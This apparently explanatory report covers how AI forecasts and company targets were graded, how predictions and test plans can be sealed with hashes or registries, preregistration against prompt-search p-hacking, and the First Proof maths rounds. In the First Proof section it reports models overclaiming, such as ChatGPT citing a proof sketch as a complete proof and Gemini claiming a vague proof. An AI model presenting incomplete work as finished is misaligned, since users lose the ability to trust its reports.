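Cotra gave AI a 20% chance of being able to write, "from scratch", a paper that could get into a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. This was her hardest forecast to score. By August, AI agents had found computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and she announced on X that AI had beaten her prediction. Several people objected that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves. She then called the case ambiguous but "beaten in spirit",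 because she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics. She adds in a footnote that AI still writes so poorly that it might not do the task by the end of the year.

This decision has a large effect on her score. Her Brier score for all ten forecasts would be 0.16 if AI had not written the paper and 0.22 if it had. Both figures treat the other nine August verdicts as final, with the visual novel counted as a success and the party as a failure. She leaned towards the ruling that makes her forecast look worse, which is some reason to trust her. But a forecaster may care about more than the score, and that ruling also fits her warning that society is unprepared for fast progress.

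The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November doesn't settle the matter either, because although the result is easily important enough for a top journal, a mathematician guided the work and released it as code. Cotra could have avoided the problem by making two forecasts, one about AI proving a publishable theorem without help and one about AI writing a paper that referees would accept without a human rewriting it. The first might have come true by August even if the second did not.

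### OpenAI's automated research intern

Company targets are harder to score because the speaker can influence the result. In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). He also wrote on X that these were internal goals and that "we may totally fail".

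MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) treated this as an aim, while The Information described a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. An outcome with a 30% chance can be plausible, so a miss would not have shown that Altman was wrong.

The announcement did not define "intern-level". In March 2026, six months before the deadline, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an intern that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days. OpenAI therefore didn't invent this standard after seeing the result, but the standard had no pass mark. Before the deadline, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. This is a reasonable informal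 test, but Brown was judging his own employer's model.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI named no outside test, either when it set the target or when it declared success. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticized the company for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and publishing the result itself.

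Much of the evidence OpenAI published concerns how heavily its researchers use the agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how long the agents ran, so eight hours of work count the same whether the agent makes a discovery or achieves nothing. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless calls it three days of research output.

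The success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Success generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, so this doesn't contradict the claim. However, it is still unclear how much direction a task of several days needs, and an AI intern would be less useful if it needed frequent help.

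OpenAI published further measurements in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. OpenAI never set a pass mark, so it is unclear whether these results are good enough for an intern. The evaluator METR provides some outside support for the general trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) draws on tests of public models and did not check OpenAI's claim about its internal systems. It adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

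OpenAI probably met its target as it defined it, but the definition was so loose that a sceptic could hardly have shown otherwise. A stricter version would have let an outside evaluator draw 50 tasks from researchers' real work, each needing two or three days, and mix the agents' results with those of human interns. Researchers would then have graded the work without knowing who did it, using a pass mark and a limit on interventions that had both been published in October 2025.

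### Amodei's prediction about code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted more specifically that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. The word "may" makes the second part almost impossible to refute, but it was soon left out. A photo caption in Fore (2025), *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, says that AI will be writing all code by the same time next year.

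The six months ended in September 2025. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged that the industry had not reached 90%. But Amodei said in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, he said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly".

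Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) gives the most careful case against Amodei's prediction. It generously assumes the prediction was about Anthropic alone, and counts the lines that employees merge into shared code. On that measure, it estimates that AI was writing about 50% of the code across the company, and 90% on only a minority of teams. The share would be closer to 90% if it included useful scripts that people run once and discard. Outsiders can't check the estimate because it relies partly on private conversations with employees. They can't check Amodei's figure either, because he didn't say how Anthropic had measured it.

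Amodei's prediction failed on the ordinary reading, which covers the whole industry, and probably also on the generous one. Redwood Research thought it would come true after 9 to 15 months instead of six. The technology blogger John Gruber thought that AI might well be producing 90% of new lines of code by March 2026, but he offered no measurement (*Claim Chowder*, Daring Fireball, 2026). The prediction would still have been fairly useful to someone planning for 2026.

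The Redwood Research article estimates that its author would have won a little over one bit of credit from Amodei, whose words it interprets as implying a 65% chance of success within six months. One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2, so the author would have needed to put the chance of failure at a little over 70%, compared with Amodei's 35%. The author predicted that Amodei would be wrong but gave no probability beforehand, so the score can only be estimated.

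### How "AI 2027" has been graded

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published "AI 2027", a story about how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027, with many figures tied to specific dates. In the story, AI takes over coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group has graded the scenario twice by estimating the pace of real events relative to the story. At a pace of 0.5, events that take one year in the story would take two in reality.

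*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimates that progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

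The average depends on choices that the group made after seeing the results. The mean across individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. The group preferred to average by category because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. This is a fair reason, and the choice made the group's own forecast look worse, but it would have been better to publish the averaging rule with the scenario.

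A larger problem came from an error in one of the original scenario's graphs, which showed how long a coding task AI would be able to complete, measured by the time a person would need. The group reported that progress was running at 66% of the pace on the published curve and 104% of the pace on a corrected one. The published curve should count when judging the group's forecasting record, since that is what readers saw. The corrected curve is more useful for judging the underlying model.

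In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to roughly 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two estimates don't cover the same predictions. Removing the SWE-bench miss would raise the average, but they also removed predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace. They admit two clear misses: public concern about AI had not risen on their chosen measure, and China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario describes.

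AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025, but in April 2026 its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

A much larger revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of "AI 2027" on this measure. They now think that AI that can replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

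Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. If METR is right, that forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so the forecast is being scored against an uncertain estimate.

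Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data published by OpenAI and Google to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He calculates that the task lengths in "AI 2027" are more than 100 times those that AI handles with 80% reliability inside either company. The AI Futures Project had graded its curve against METR's coding tests, which are tidier than everyday research, so the scenario can be roughly right about the tests but badly wrong about what people can delegate to AI at work. Naam's comparison is more relevant for readers who used the curve to judge what they could delegate.

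### What forecasts, targets and promises need to state

Altman's announcement caused confusion partly because people use the same sort of sentence for three different commitments.

| Commitment | What the speaker means | What they must state | Who should score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | This has a certain chance of happening | The event, the date and a probability | Someone without a stake in the result, named in advance |
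| Target | We will try to make this happen | The event, the date and a pass mark | An outside evaluator with access to the system |
| Promise | We will do this, and you can hold us to it | The action, the date, any valid excuses and the penalty for failure | The people to whom the speaker made the promise, or an arbiter they accept |

A company can sensibly set a target that it will probably miss, so a miss doesn't show poor judgement unless the company also gave a probability. Hitting a target doesn't prove much foresight either, since the company may have moved staff and computers onto the project to make the date. A promise should concern something the speaker controls, so OpenAI can promise to publish its measurements every quarter, but it can't honestly promise that a research idea will work. In September it said only that it planned to keep reporting on its progress, which isn't a promise,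 though it did publish again in November.

A condition can also make a forecast hard to score. The AI Futures Project's new dates assume no "substantial deliberate slowdown", and its authors are urging companies to slow down. If AI companies paused for two months in 2027 and the forecast failed, someone would have to decide whether the pause was substantial. The milestone is also partly hypothetical, because it depends on whether a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones. A named panel could settle both questions, but only if the authors appointed it before the end of 2027.

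Many forecasters grade their own predictions, and some publish the grades. The State of AI Report, an annual review, publishes a verdict and a justification for each of its 69 forecasts since 2018. The verdicts are 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This is much better than leaving readers to remember only the hits. But the summary gives no probabilities, so the 48% hit rate could reflect either poor judgement or a willingness to make bold predictions.

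Outsiders already score some forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey by AI Digest, whose organisers wrote the questions and later resolved them. Cotra took part and overestimated progress on most benchmarks, but she greatly underestimated revenue. She predicted about $17 billion for the leading AI companies, and the organisers put the actual figure at $30.5 billion.

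The organisers may have contributed to Cotra's error. They had told participants that revenue at the end of 2024 was about $4.5 billion, and she believes she multiplied that figure by the growth she expected. A friend later estimated the starting figure at $6.4 billion. With that figure and the same growth rate, Cotra would have predicted about $24 billion.

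## How can a prediction, an answer or a test plan be fixed in advance?

The wording of Ajeya Cotra's forecast about Slay the Spire 2 was easier to satisfy in August 2026 than it had been in January. Readers could notice the difference because she had published the January version in full. A dated public copy is enough to fix most forecasts in advance.

Sometimes the author has to keep the text secret for a while. Publishing the answers to a test spoils it, and a forecast by someone at an AI company might reveal an unreleased model. In these cases, the author can publish a **commitment**, a code that fixes the text without revealing it, and publish the text later.

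### Sealing a text with a hash

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common choice for commitments, always produces 64 characters, using only digits and the letters a to f. The code for "abc" begins ba7816bf on every computer. Adding a space or changing one letter gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its code, or to find two texts with the same code.

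Suppose that a forecaster called Ana wants to seal a prediction about whether an AI will win a mathematics contest.

1. Ana writes out the whole prediction, including the question, the deadline and the resolution criteria.
2. She adds a random string of 32 characters, which her computer generates.
3. She runs SHA-256 on the text and the string together, and publishes the code where other people can see when it appeared.
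4. After the contest she publishes the text and the string. Anyone can run SHA-256 on them and check that the result matches her code.

If Ana changes "will" to "will not" before the last step, the codes won't match. She also has to keep an exact copy, because if she loses the string or adds a line break, she can't prove what she predicted.

The random string stops people from guessing the prediction. If Ana sealed only the word "yes", a reader could compute the codes for "yes" and "no" and see which one she had published. Longer predictions are also easy to guess if the reader knows their form. For example, there are about 369,000 ways to complete "There is a __% chance that AI will do this by __" with a whole percentage and a day in the next ten years. A laptop can try them all in about a second. But a string of 32 random characters from the same set of 16 has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible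 values. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10¹⁹ years.

Adding the string doesn't help Ana cheat. To open a sealed "yes" as a "no", she would need to find another string that gives "no" the same code, and nobody knows how to do that. But she has to seal the question along with the answer, or she could decide later which question her "yes" was answering.

### What a seal cannot prove

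A matching code proves that the text existed when Ana published the code, but not that she didn't yet know the result. An engineer who has already watched a model solve a problem can publish a code for the prediction that it will do so, then reveal the text when the company announces the result. The code also contains no date, so readers have to trust the date on the site where it appeared.

A seal also doesn't prove that Ana made only one prediction. If a test has ten problems, she can seal eleven predictions, from "the AI will solve none" to "the AI will solve all ten", and open only the correct one. Because every code is genuine, she appears to have predicted the exact score. With 1,024 seals, she could cover every possible set of answers to ten yes-or-no questions and open only the set that is entirely correct.

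Readers therefore need to know how many commitments Ana made. She can announce beforehand that she will publish only one code on the question, list all her codes on a single page, and agree that any code she hasn't opened by a certain date counts as a miss. Readers should ignore codes she later claims to have published under another name, since she might have used ten names.

The same trick works with research plans, since someone can privately register many and mention only the one that succeeded. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point to two safeguards. AsPredicted, a site for registering studies, flags and blocks near-duplicate plans. OSF, a larger registry, lets researchers keep a plan private only for a limited period. These rules make the trick harder, but someone could still spread the plans across accounts or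 registries.

### Who keeps the record

An organiser can publish an encrypted copy of the text instead of a hash and release the key later, as the First Proof mathematicians did with their answers. The public then has the encrypted text, so the organiser can't lose it and can leave the key with someone trustworthy. But some widely used encryption methods let a careful cheat build one file that decrypts to different texts with different keys. An organiser can rule this out by also publishing a hash of the text combined with a random string.

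A third-party registry stores the plan itself and records the date. Readers have to trust the registry, but they don't need cryptography to compare the plan with the finished study. OSF alone hosts more than 100,000 public registrations, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*.

Many AI researchers do neither and instead keep a dated file in their own project repository. Rhodes and Singer (2026) fixed some of their predictions in the analysis code for *BMMS*, a study of whether language models follow written rules. They state in the appendix that this is not a registration, because a third party can't verify that nobody altered the record afterwards. They are right, since a repository's owner can set its dates and rewrite its history before making it public. However, the paper's main text still uses the word "pre-registered".

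| Method | What the public sees at first | Who vouches for the date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash with a random string | A code | The site that shows the code | The author can lose or withhold the text |
| Encrypted text | A scrambled file | The site that hosts the file | Some methods let one file open to two texts |
| Third-party registry | The plan, at once or after a delay | The registry | Readers must trust the registry |
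| File in the author's repository | Often nothing until the study comes out | The author | The author can rewrite the history |

A researcher who prefers a repository can fix its main weakness in a few minutes by posting the file's hash elsewhere on the day they lock the file.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

A psychologist who registers a plan before recruiting volunteers can't have chosen it by trying twenty analyses on their answers. But a researcher who studies an AI model can run the whole experiment in one night, keep the version that worked and register it the next day. The registry's date will be accurate, even though the plan didn't constrain the experiment.

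Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem by registering plans for models that companies have not yet released. They worry about **p-hacking**, or adjusting an analysis until the result is statistically significant. They imagine a nutrition researcher who asks a language model to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after a treatment. The first prompt shows no effect, so the researcher rewords it and changes the settings until one version does. Anyone who reruns that version on the same model will probably get the same answer, so the false result looks reproducible.

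Under their protocol, the researcher settles the method using current models and registers it, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The researcher then runs the real test on the first eligible model to come out.

The researchers tested the protocol on two tasks with no effect to find, so any positive result had to be false. In the first, a model labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human or AI-written. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the researchers assumed that people wrote all of them. They counted a result as hacked if the model labelled at least 3% as AI-written. In the second, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. Nobody had received any treatment, and the second day actually had fewer calories in 49% of the pairs. The researchers counted a result as hacked if the model chose the second day at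 least 53% of the time.

The researchers tried 11 configurations, each a combination of prompt and settings, on 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. One prompt included a hint that polished or generic writing might come from an AI, and another described the diet treatment as promising. Other configurations included worked examples, made answers more random or asked about ten items at once. On 25 March 2026, the researchers registered the data, configurations, thresholds and eligibility rules on AsPredicted. They then tested six models released after that date: xAI's Grok 4.20 and 4.3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

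Grok 4.20 came out first, on 31 March, so it provided the registered test. Counting the two tasks separately, seven configurations had produced false results on the previous model, GPT 5.4. Six of them did not produce false results on Grok 4.20, but the high-randomness setting in the diet task did so again.

| Comparison | False results on one model | Disappeared on the next model |
|---|---|---|
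| Registered test, GPT 5.4 to Grok 4.20 | 7 | 6 (86%) |
| Peer reviews, all 20 models | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries, all 20 models | 44 | 32 (73%) |

With only seven cases, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 97% even if the cases were independent, and they all involve the same two models. The researchers disclose in a footnote that GPT 5.4 was missing from the registered list of earlier models. Starting from GPT 5.4 didn't make their result look better, because if they had started from the next most recent model, GPT 5.3, all five of its false results would have disappeared on Grok 4.20.

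The diet threshold is a bigger weakness. Someone picking days by coin toss would reach 53% about 31% of the time. By the study's calculation, a result needs to reach 59% to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only two of the 44 false results did. Many of the others were probably chance fluctuations, which a second test on fresh diaries would usually have removed too.

The study's full table of results supports this reading. In the diet task, 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) were false positives. When a configuration produced a false positive on one model, it produced another on the next model 27% of the time, barely above the overall rate. For the peer reviews, the two rates were 12% and 26%, so the effect of some configurations did carry over between models. The protocol removes most of what a researcher gains by searching for a favourable configuration, but it can't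 fix a test that gives false positives too easily.

A dishonest researcher could try to beat the protocol by registering whichever configuration had worked best on the latest model or most often in the past. Even then, at least 60% of the false results disappeared, or at least half when the researchers analyzed each company's models separately. The protocol also didn't noticeably hide real effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs, tests on the next model confirmed these effects about as often as repeat tests on the same model did.

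Waiting for a new model without registering would not have been enough. Four of the six later models gave a false result with at least one configuration, which a researcher could have found by searching again. The median wait for an eligible model would have been about ten days.

People who disagree about AI capabilities could borrow this design by registering a set of problems, a harness and a pass mark, then running the test on the next model from any of several companies. Neither side could tune the test to that model unless they had early access to it, as employees and outside testers sometimes do. The sceptic would have a slight advantage, because a harness built around an older model may not get the best out of a newer one. The design can't settle a claim about a model that is already public, which would require problems that nobody has yet tried on it.

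### What a test plan should contain

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* shows how many choices a test plan has to fix. It tests whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The experiment has 2,430 possible versions, which combine nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the anchoring index, but scores across the versions ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could have picked a version to support almost any conclusion, including that models are pushed away from the anchor.

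The paper proposes a template to prevent this. Its main fields are:

| Field | What the researcher writes down |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and the date of access |
| Settings | Randomness, seeds, and limits on tokens, time and retries |
| Prompts | The full wording, including system messages and examples |
| Pilot work | How many prompts and models the researcher tried, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis |
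| Main analysis | The outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it |
| AI graders | The grader's version and prompt, and what to do when graders disagree or refuse |
| Bad outputs | How to treat refusals and malformed answers |
| Robustness checks | Every variant to be run, with a promise to report them all |
| Staged decisions | Rules for changing the test after a pilot |
| Sharing | Where the outputs, data and code will appear |
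| Declaration | A statement that data collection has not begun |

Researchers can adapt a test without improvising if they decide in advance how the results of one stage will change the next. For example, they can write in the plan that they will add 500 tokens of context if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, and switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it is above 90%.

The pilot field depends on researchers' honesty, since a registry has no record of what they ran privately. It is still worth including because a researcher who leaves out forty failed prompts has made a false statement, which others could discover through a colleague or a stored log.

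Thomas and colleagues add a field for how the future model will be chosen, with criteria precise enough for a stranger to apply. Under their own plan, they would also discard a model's results if more than half of its answers were invalid. The rule mattered because Gemini 3 Pro Preview produced no usable results on either task.

*Evaluation Cards* covers a test from design to publication. Its reporting framework draws on 52 papers and lists preregistration under design. A separate group of pre-run items covers the protocol, scoring rules, held-out data, pilots, baselines and contamination checks. But the cards include only what normally appears in published documents, and leave commitments made before a run to separate registries. This keeps the cards easy to fill in, and a form completed after publication would be poor evidence of an earlier decision. Readers who want to know whether the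 testers chose their pass mark in advance still have to find the registration.

### Locked criteria in an invented physics

Pass marks are especially easy to loosen when the grader has to judge prose. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can work out the laws of unfamiliar worlds. In one world, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so a pushed block moves at full speed immediately and stops when the push ends. The model reads twelve everyday observations, proposes rules, restates them in a usable form and predicts what will happen in new situations. It then checks its work for mistakes.

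Before collecting any data, Zhang put the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts for each world into one file. The file's header contains a SHA-256 hash of its content. Whenever someone saves a change to the repository, automatic checks recompute the hash and reject the change if the two hashes differ. When Zhang finds a flaw, the correction goes into a new version with its own hash. Any report of results under the new version must mention the change, and the old version stays available.

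The models passed 6 of 15 trials in the force-and-speed world. A trial counted as a pass only if the rules were correct and well organised, without redundant statements. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five of its trials but failed three for poor organisation. Dropping the organisation requirement afterwards would have raised the total from 6 to 9 (40% to 60%), and the change would have been easy to defend because most readers care more about the physics than about tidy rules.

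The lock reliably catches accidental edits and changes by collaborators, but Zhang overstates its strength by calling it irreversible. The repository's owner could switch off the checks and rebuild the history before publication, so outsiders need a copy of the code that the owner doesn't control.

### When the registered prediction fails

Fixing a prediction in advance is useful only if the author reports it when it turns out to be wrong. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026) reports that its central prediction was wrong. In the study, 32 copies of a small language model debated whether a claim about the climate was true, and each copy read messages from only some of the others. Fukushima used 31,824 questions put to single copies to predict that the group could no longer settle on the wrong answer once its members read,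 on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31.

The registered test used groups in which at most a quarter of members started with the right answer. If the theory was correct, fewer than 20% of these groups would agree on the wrong answer once members read little enough. Over 1,414 debates, the rate fell from 98% to 75% as members read less, still far above 20%. Even when three quarters of members started with the right answer, it won in only 28–45% of debates.

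Fukushima traced the failure to the wording of the claims. The model leans towards one answer before it receives any messages, and the strength of this lean varies from claim to claim. The prediction had used an average from 17 other claims, on which the model leaned more towards the right answer than it did on the four in the debates. The same equations reproduced the results fairly well with each claim's own figure. Fukushima states that this calculation came after the debates, so it explains the results but did not predict them.

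The pass mark was also flawed because the theory describes where a group ends up eventually, but the debates lasted only eight rounds. When Fukushima simulated the original theory for eight rounds, about two thirds of the groups near the predicted threshold still agreed on the wrong answer, so the theory would have failed the 20% test there even if it had been correct. Running the simulation before registering the plan would have revealed the mistake.

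Two days after registering the first prediction, Fukushima registered a second experiment to separate three possible explanations for the lean. The new experiment reversed the wording of the four false claims and added three true ones. In all seven cases the groups moved towards agreeing with the statement they were given, as only one of the three explanations had predicted. This result is much better evidence than the explanation alone, although Fukushima's registrations were hashed files in the project's own repository.

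In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied whether language models can predict their own behaviour, and found that a model's answers about itself were no more accurate than its answers about AI agents in general. They set numerical bounds for their main claims after working with one part of the data and before scoring the rest. They also wrote down what the paper would say if each claim failed, which made it harder to soften the wording later. Of 13 expected outcomes, nine held, one held partly and three did not.

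One of the failures shows why the researchers needed held-out data. They had tried to predict a model's behaviour by watching it in practice scenarios. In the first part of the data, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour rose by 0.22 when the scenarios' writer had seen the real test questions. In the second, held-out part, it fell by 0.01. Without the held-out data, the paper would probably have reported the improvement as a finding.

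### Is a fixed plan worth the trouble?

Researchers often discover what a model can do by playing with it, and a strict plan might discourage this. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* argues that people can still explore as much as they like, provided they label the results as exploratory and confirm the important ones in a registered follow-up. This argument is convincing for AI, because a follow-up may take days, as Fukushima's did, while a psychologist might need another year. It is weaker if journals and the press treat exploratory work as inferior, because researchers then have a reason to omit the label.

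The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt that registration does much good when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. The paper answers that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a favourable result, so readers need more protection. Both points are partly right, because low costs make selective reporting more tempting but also make it easy to run the experiment secretly before registering it. Registering an experiment on a future model, or using unreleased problems, guards against this much better than a signed declaration.

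Sharing the code, which many AI researchers already do, doesn't replace a plan. Other people can rerun the final version, but they can't see the prompts and models that the researcher abandoned.

Models are replaced quickly, so a plan that names one may be out of date before the study is finished. The company may also withdraw the model or change it without changing its name. A rule for choosing among future models avoids most of these problems, but the plan also needs a fallback in case the chosen model fails. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash met the registered criteria but then gave no usable answers in the diet task.

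Plans can also contain mistakes, like Fukushima's eight-round test. Researchers can correct a mistake with a dated amendment, and if they do this before seeing any results, the amended plan is as good as a new one. An amendment made after the results are in can only explain them, so the original verdict should stay in the paper beside the corrected analysis. Fukushima's paper does this under the heading "The pre-registered prediction fails".

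## What did the three First Proof rounds find about AI and research mathematics?

First Proof, the series of challenges that uses solved but unpublished problems, combines several of these methods. The problems came from mathematicians' own work, so the organisers know that each has an answer and roughly how much effort it took to find. They ran three rounds in 2026, each with ten new problems.

| | Round one, February | Round two, June | Round three, October |
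|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who could enter | Anyone | Systems using public models | Systems using public models |
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | The organisers | The organisers |
| Time allowed | About a week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Grading | Informal discussion | Expert referees | Expert referees, with negative marks |
| Best single system | 5 or 6 problems | 6 problems | 9 problems |
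| Solved by at least one system | Perhaps 8 | 7 | 10 |

### Round one: an open experiment

On 5 February Abouzaid and ten other mathematicians published ten questions with encrypted copies of their answers, which they decrypted on 13 February. Most of the questions came from lemmas in larger papers they had not yet released. They asked entrants to share full transcripts but didn't verify how anyone had produced an answer.

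The organisers also ran their own small test of ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. They gave the models the questions without follow-up conversation, using one prompt that allowed web searches and another that discouraged them. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, only the answers to questions 9 and 10 were correct.

Earlier work may have helped the AI with questions 9 and 10. Question 9, set by Joe Kileel, was a variant of a theorem Kileel had published in 2024. On question 10, the AI's method was faster than that of Tamara Kolda, who had set the question, but she traced its main idea to an existing paper that the AI had not cited. Earlier work didn't guarantee success, though. Martin Hairer had once posted a short sketch of a proof for question 1 on his website, and ChatGPT cited the sketch as though it were a complete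 proof.

Some of the wrong answers solved an easier problem. Lauren Williams had asked for a random process that settles into a particular distribution, and had ruled out building the process from the distribution's formula. The systems used a standard method that builds it from that formula. On Daniel Spielman's question about networks, ChatGPT wrote that it could not find the answer and proved a smaller result, while Gemini claimed a proof that was vague about the final steps.

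OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published answers from their own systems. The reported number of problems solved in the round ranges from two to eight, mainly because reports count different things.

| Problems solved | What the number covers |
|---|---|
| 2 | The organisers' own tests of public models |
| 3 | Those two, plus one that outsiders solved with harnesses |
| 5 | OpenAI's internal model, after mathematicians had examined its proofs |
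| 6 | Google DeepMind's system Aletheia, including one proof that experts dispute |
| 8 | Everything that either company solved at least partly |

OpenAI at first thought that six of its ten answers were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* gives later counts of five problems solved by OpenAI and six by Google, with eight solved between them. If those counts are right, both companies solved three of the same problems, OpenAI alone solved two, and Google alone solved three.

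None of these numbers measures what AI did on its own. The rules barred human mathematical input, but nobody enforced them, and OpenAI said its models had worked with "expert feedback" during a week-long sprint. Google said its system had received "absolutely no human intervention", but outsiders could not check this. The companies may have beaten the public efforts because they had better models, better harnesses or help from mathematicians, and the round's results don't show which.

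Daniel Litt, the mathematician who bet against Tamay Besiroglu, said that the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" alongside the eight or so solutions. A mathematician who wanted to use one of the good proofs would have had to search through this output to find it.

### Round two: the organisers run the systems

In the second round, entrants gave the organisers software that would read all ten problems, work without further input and finish within 24 hours. It could use any amount of computing, but only models that the public could access on 28 May. Entrants also had to let the organisers publish their code and logs.

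Around 30 referees graded the answers, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Each answer carried a random animal name so that referees didn't know which system had written it. Two or three specialists read each answer and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. An editorial board turned their recommendations into one verdict per answer, and the top two ratings counted as passes.

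The boundary between minor and major revisions therefore decided which answers passed. An answer with a gap needed only minor revisions if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fill the gap without checking the repair. Referees had to pass a correct and comprehensible proof even if it was badly written or cited its sources poorly.

At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. The table counts the editorial verdicts in the report by Abouzaid and colleagues.

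| System | Team | Main model | Passes | Cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

In total, 17 of 39 answers passed, three needed major revisions and referees rejected 19. The fortieth answer is missing because errors on OpenAI's servers stopped ProofCouncil from producing anything for problem 6. The organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed, since ChatGPT did and ProofCouncil had matched or beaten it on every other problem. This may be why Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, credited the best system with "six or seven" problems.

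Technical faults affected other results too. The organisers obtained ChatGPT's answer to problem 6 on a separate retry, a second chance that ProofCouncil did not get. The Princeton team reported that timeouts or a similar fault had corrupted at least four calls to its model, so the team's single pass is weak evidence about Gemini's mathematical ability.

The results for harnesses were mixed. ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT failed, but it cost $1,025 for the pair, compared with $27 for ChatGPT's failed attempts. The UCLA harness passed exactly the same five problems as plain ChatGPT and cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil's result supports the organisers' view that a harness can improve on its underlying model, but the UCLA result suggests that spending more doesn't reliably solve more problems.

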